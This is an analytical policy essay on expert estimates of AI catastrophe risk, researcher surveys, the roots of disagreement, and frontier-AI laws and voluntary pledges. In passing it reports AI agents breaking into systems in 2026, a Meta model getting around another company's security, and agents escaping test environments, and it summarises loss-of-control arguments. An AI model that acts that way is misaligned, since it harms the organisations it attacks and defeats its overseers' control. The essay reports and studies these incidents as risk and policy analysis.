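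The time period matters as much. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI at more than 10% within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, gives two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. At a constant annual risk, Hubinger's minimum is about 1% a year and Williams's conditional figure is about 33%.

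Some people avoid giving an overall number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His phrase could mean 2% or 40%. In a September interview covered by International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, Amodei declined to give a single figure because it would make the outcome sound like a roll of the dice. He thought the chance of something going wrong was very low if the industry and governments chose well, and possibly above 10% if they chose badly.

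Even one well-informed person can give widely different numbers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, as about 50%. In August 2026 he said 10% to 20%, and added that anybody who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. In September he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. The questions differed, so these numbers may conflict less than they appear to.

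All these figures are for AI as a whole, but the claim about noisy developers is about a particular release. If the field carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, spread evenly over a hundred major releases, each release carries a risk of about 0.2%. A company head could sincerely state a p(doom) of 20% and still think their own next model is safe enough to release.

A developer could also think the danger is substantial and go ahead anyway. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts estimates by Altman, Amodei and Musk at about 10% to 25% and notes that all three have kept developing AI at full speed. The paper predates the pauses of 2026, but their behavior fits a willingness to take risks, or a belief that rivals would build the technology regardless, better than it fits a low estimate of the danger.

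### Reasons to say more or less than one believes

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their wording for the press. He also thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it but felt locked in a race. The two companies have the same grade for risk assessment, so if Coxon is right, differences in recruitment or culture probably explain the contrast better than differences in evidence. However, he is one witness, and he was publicly criticising both companies.

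Others have a reason to exaggerate. A warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power, and it may help a company's leader persuade governments to restrain rivals. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. She was speaking in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Irving gave his 50% estimate in the same series, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

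These insiders work or have worked at the best-informed companies, and their high estimates would fit the claim. But Palisade found them through its own contacts, and safety team members were over-represented. Palisade acknowledges that the people who agreed to an interview were mainly those who had something to say.

If people routinely softened their public estimates, anonymous estimates should be higher. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one commenter considered this explanation but found that earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower estimates than the survey under discussion. Estimates may therefore depend more on who responds than on whether they are anonymous.

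### Thousands of researchers

Surveys collect estimates from far more people than there are AI companies. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers who have published at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The 5% median mentioned earlier was their answer to a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

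AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. On the same question, the median doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When the team pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

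Only about one in ten researchers replied, and those who worry about the risk may have been more likely to do so. Of those who replied, 51% put the risk at 10% or more. If such researchers were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be 34%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 26%, which is still about a quarter of the field.

Self-selection can raise a group's average risk estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject put the risk at 50.5% on average beforehand, compared with 16.2% among the researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023. The gap in time and the small change in wording may account for some of the difference. Selection can also lower estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that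 surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. But people who expect AI to become very powerful may fear it more for that reason.

The researchers' answers also depend heavily on wording. Portfolio reports that they gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation, which sounds much the same. The gap suggests that even specialists' answers contain a lot of noise. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry when they could answer freely, though a person can think a disaster 10% likely and still worry more about something else.

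At least one researcher in six put the risk at 10% or more without preferring slower development. Although 51% gave an estimate that high, 34% said a slower pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Another 34% chose a faster pace and 29% the current one.

The survey cannot show whether staff at well-informed companies worry more than staff elsewhere. AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the venues it recruits from. The answers also predate the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. The news site Cybernews polled researchers after the break-ins, from 1 to 9 October 2026, but reached only 103. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% of them found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years,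 and 8% found it not at all plausible.

### Whether knowledge goes with concern

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared what experts knew about AI safety with how much they worried. Field emailed about 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about two-thirds from academic researchers, 16% from people in industry and 9% from safety researchers. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight terms, four from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning, and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

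One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well. The more familiar they were with it, the less they tended to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). Another term, "scalable oversight", covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew it, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

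The correlation between unfamiliarity and low concern is −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers, though Field calls the link strong. If all 111 answered, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.05 and −0.40. The 15% is about four people. Field also examined many pairs of terms and statements, a few of which would look significant by chance.

It is also unclear whether studying the arguments makes people worry or whether worried people are more likely to study them. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme for people who want to work on the problem. They were far more concerned than the academics and engineers, and they knew the vocabulary, so they alone could have produced much of the correlation.

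In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, so learning more could still make a difference.

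It is also doubtful that Field measured the knowledge a developer needs. An engineer who had spent six months testing a model's hacking skill might never have heard the term "instrumental convergence". The safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that they were the poorly informed group. One respondent objected to a reading because it extrapolated a trend into the future, which he thought no scientist should do.

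People who know more about AI seem to be more optimistic about it, at least when experts are compared with the public. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median member of the public expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2037, while the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) said 2028. The public expected slower progress than the experts did, so its pessimism doesn't simply come from being more impressed by the technology. Pew's experts may have been optimistic partly because they earn their living from AI. Pew also asked about AI's overall effects, so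 its result doesn't directly contradict Field's.

Noise alone would not shift the average answer, but Field found that less familiar respondents were less concerned on average. This is limited evidence that they lean towards optimism, which may come from bias or from an optimistic prior.

### Disagreement about evidence or about premises

A low estimate can also come from a considered argument. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued on Lex Fridman's podcast that AI will improve gradually enough for people to correct its faults as they appear. He expected each person to have an AI assistant that filters out manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter does. He also argued that countermeasures have followed earlier technological breakthroughs, and that new methods spread too fast for any one actor to gain a lasting advantage. LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, and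 he still considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Scribner.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments like this one from 493 episodes of the podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. They split each argument into five types of premise: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the premises where each pair first diverged. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

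Factual claims made up 39% of the premises on existential risk but only 19% of the root disagreements. Claims about causes accounted for 40% of those disagreements, forecasts for 26% and values for 11%. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the risk at 99.99%, both regard extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

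The most common pessimistic argument was that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans. Ten optimistic speakers saw no credible route to superintelligence in the near future. Others argued that people design AI, whereas evolution shaped animals, so AI will lack the drives that would lead it to harm us. Neither optimistic argument depends on how many tests a particular company has run.

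This suggests that much of the disagreement is about premises, which act like a prior in the earlier calculations, and that thin testing explains only part of it. But Koçak and colleagues studied what podcast guests said, and few guests discuss the test results of an unreleased model. Forecasts also depend partly on evidence. Someone who had watched AI agents escape a test environment might expect trouble sooner than someone who had only read about it.

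Developers reached different conclusions after similar break-ins in 2026. Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had found ways around another company's security, according to The New Indian Express' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. A month later, Zuckerberg argued that each company could set its own pace. He may have thought the incident minor and fixable, as LeCun's premises would suggest, or judged that a slowdown would hurt Meta more than it would hurt the leading companies.

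## Rules that exempt smaller developers

If random error explains even some harmful releases, extra testing should do the most good at the developer that tests least. California, New York and Illinois do roughly the opposite in their laws on the strongest AI models, which put the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawmakers had reasons that the calculations leave out, and for some dangers the calculations also support watching the large companies.

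### Where extra testing does the most good

In the earlier example with four careful developers and one noisy one, at least one developer goes ahead with a release worth −1 about 37% of the time. Halving the noisy developer's noise, from 2 to 1, cuts this to 23%. Halving the noise of all four careful developers, from 0.5 to 0.25, cuts it only to 31%, because they rarely make this mistake.

The first option also needs far fewer new tests, because a developer must run four times as many independent tests to halve its noise. If the noisy developer has run 4 tests and each careful developer has run 64, the noisy developer needs 12 more, while the careful developers need 768 more in total.

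But the comparison depends on how harmful the release is.

| True value of the release | Chance that someone goes ahead | If the noisy developer halves its noise | If all four careful developers halve theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 70% | 65% | 45% |
| −1 | 37% | 23% | 31% |
| −2 | 16% | 2% | 16% |

For a mildly harmful release, improving the careful developers' estimates prevents more mistakes than improving the noisy developer's, because there are four careful developers and each often misjudges a small harm. But these laws address severe harms, where the noisy developer matters most. California defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

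A regulator could instead require the noisy developer to leave a safety margin by releasing only when its estimate exceeded 1. The group's chance of a harmful release would fall to the same 23%. But the developer would publish a release worth +1 only half the time, compared with 84% if it halved its noise and kept its threshold at 0.

Barring the noisy developer altogether would cut the chance to 9%, lower than under either option. This comes out ahead because the example leaves out the benefits of competition and the drawbacks of leaving a technology in the hands of four companies. Anyone who uses the example to argue for strict rules on small developers has to account for both.

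### What the size thresholds cover

California passed the first of the three laws, SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The other states have largely copied these tests, and a federal bill uses the same compute threshold.

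| Rule | Compute threshold | Size test for the heaviest duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Enacted; safety frameworks due from January 2028 |
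| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| US FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Bill, under revision |

In California, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still report critical safety incidents within 15 days and publish a short report on each new model, covering matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how much outsiders were involved. Smaller developers are therefore exempt from the work that would make their risk estimates less noisy.

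The law also forbids every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Because of this exception, the rule deters lying more than guessing. A developer that sincerely reported a low risk after five clean tests might be within the law, depending on what a court considered reasonable.

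Illinois goes further with the largest developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first American law to require an annual independent third-party audit, which applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Law firms differ on whether the law covers smaller developers at all. Akerman treats everyone below the revenue threshold as exempt and expects the law to cover perhaps a dozen companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reads it as covering all developers above the compute threshold, with extra duties for the large ones.

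Two late entrants, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), are therefore in the heaviest tier. This matters because SpaceXAI reported much thinner testing than the leaders. Alibaba Cloud would easily pass the revenue test because its parent's revenue counts. DeepSeek's position is less clear, but its founder also runs a hedge fund, whose revenue might count because the definition of an affiliate includes companies under common control. Z.ai and Mistral have no parent company to put them over the revenue threshold, so they are the most likely of the well-known late entrants to escape the heavier duties.

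All four could be entirely exempt from the state laws if their models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Developers seldom publish this figure, so outsiders usually have to estimate it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models exceed the threshold so far, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

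Distillation is a common, cheap way for developers to catch up, in which they train a smaller model on a larger one's answers to give it similar abilities. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, and counted a developer as large if it had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how the state then adopted California's definitions. California's law does not mention distillation. Under that law, computing spent on modifying an existing model counts towards the total, but for a new model trained on another's answers, only the new model's own computing seems to count.

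The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Crowell & Moring points out that the state laws apply to any developer, foreign or domestic, whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes a Chinese company whose weights anyone can download. But the laws are harder to enforce abroad, because a $1 million fine gives a state little leverage over a company with few customers or assets there, and a fine can't undo the release of weights.

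The European Union's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and reduce the risks it finds. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold because of their abilities or reach. The Act applies to foreign developers that put models on the European market. On paper, it is much more likely than the American laws to cover Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, though its power over a company with no European business is again limited.

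In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would measure a developer's size by spending as well as revenue. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a large tier for developers that have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. That tier would include a well-funded newcomer that sells little, which the state laws put in their lighter tier. But in the July text, outside assessments apply only to the "very large" tier in the table, so most late entrants would be exempt from them.

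The bill may change a great deal. Its first version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, now wants stricter state laws to survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author has not yet agreed.

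### What companies have promised voluntarily

Voluntary pledges could in principle cover developers that the laws don't, but so far they mostly add promises from companies the laws already cover. Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists their companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or testing method, so two signatories could keep the same promise while collecting very different amounts of evidence.

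The accord includes two late entrants, Meta and xAI, but not Mistral or any Chinese developer. If xAI's auditor looks closely at how the company tests for danger, the accord could improve the risk estimates of one of the less well-informed large developers.

Anthropic and OpenAI made a stronger promise that month. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could find errors that a two- or three-week test would miss. In the five-developer example, however, this would improve the estimates of only two of the careful developers. If those two alone halved their noise, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 37% to 34%.

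The Paris Call for AI safety and security, launched on 9 November, has a different set of members. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) names ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Sakana AI. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. The signatories promised to allow some independent testing of their models and to build a common framework for evaluating them.

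Mistral's signature is the most interesting because the company had reported no danger tests. Of the four developers that got an F for risk assessment in the July AI Safety Index, it is the only one in either pact. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Still, a common framework would give Mistral evaluation methods it has not shown it has.

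Under a June executive order, the US government also offers voluntary vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the vetting framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the framework stays confidential, outsiders cannot tell how the government treats a late entrant.

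### Why lawmakers left smaller developers out

California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to track risks from "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. This is sensible for most small companies, because a start-up whose model is two years behind the leaders adds very little to the danger, even if it badly misjudges the risk.

Many compliance costs also don't shrink with the company. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 20% at one earning $10 million. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent state rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses and may drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He favored one national standard, which would reduce the burden of inconsistent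 rules without exempting anyone.

The leading companies might also welcome rules that their rivals cannot afford to follow. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). If such rules left three or four companies in control of the strongest AI, their power over customers and governments could itself become dangerous, and the companies might share the same blind spots.

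There is still a good case for watching the leading developers closely, because their agents caused the best-known break-ins of 2026 and their mistakes may do more damage. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally, and a rule aimed only at releases by late entrants would not cover those risks.

The weakest part of the case for exemption is the assumption that a small company will be far behind. Z.ai, for example, was only about four months behind Anthropic on hacking. California's lawmakers anticipated this and found that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, but its task is to keep the definition of "large frontier developer" focused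 on well-resourced companies. It is therefore unlikely to recommend covering a poorly resourced developer with a dangerous model.

### When the alternatives work

Duties could instead depend on what a model can do, regardless of how much its developer earns. This would cover an efficient late entrant and exempt a large company's harmless model. But nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so this approach conflicts with another instruction in SB 53, that the department consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them.

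A rule triggered by a model's capabilities works best when someone other than the developer does the testing, because a developer that ran only a few tests would often miss a dangerous capability and conclude that the rule didn't apply to it. A compute or spending threshold could serve as a first filter, and government evaluators could then use a short standard test to decide which models need more scrutiny. Open-weight models would have to be tested before their weights are published.

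Publicly funded testing would answer the objection about cost, and in the example a dozen extra tests would halve the noisy developer's noise. But this helps only if the developer's mistakes are random. If a developer has no bias but accepts some harm, so that its threshold is −2 instead of 0, it would go ahead with a release worth −1 about 69% of the time with noise of 2 and 84% of the time with noise of 1. Better evidence makes it more certain that the harm is within what it accepts. More tests of the same kind would not help an optimist either. If its estimates are too high by 1.5 on average and its threshold is 0, halving the noise raises its chance of going ahead with the same release from 60% to 69%.

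For either kind of developer, a regulator would need the power to delay a release or attach conditions to it. If the state could only publish the results, it would have to rely on embarrassment or customers to change the developer's decision.

Shared evaluations, like those the Paris Call envisages, would spread the cost of designing good tests across many developers. They could also weaken the unilateralist's curse. If all five developers relied on a single shared estimate with noise of 0.5, they would wrongly go ahead with a release worth −1 only 2.3% of the time. Even if the shared estimate had noise of 2, as poor as the noisy developer's own, they would wrongly go ahead 31% of the time, compared with 37% for five separate estimates.

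A common evaluation could make every developer's estimate wrong in the same way. If it made every estimate too high by 1, the five developers would all go ahead together half the time. Evaluators could limit this danger by agreeing on a minimum set of tests and encouraging each developer to add its own. Each developer would still have to run the tests on its own model.

These measures don't help if the late developer's model adds nothing to an existing danger. Once someone has published the weights of a model that is equally good at hacking, a second release gives attackers little they couldn't already get, and delaying it would mostly hurt its users. This defence doesn't fit GLM-5.3 well, because Anthropic had restricted access to its comparable model. A developer that published similar weights a few months after Z.ai could make it more convincingly.

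SB 53 allows only a narrow version of this defence. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if people can already get it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A late entrant therefore can't dismiss a danger because a rival's chatbot already gives the same instructions. This prevents a chain of developers from each using the previous release to excuse its own, though it may also make some of them assess a risk that they barely increase.
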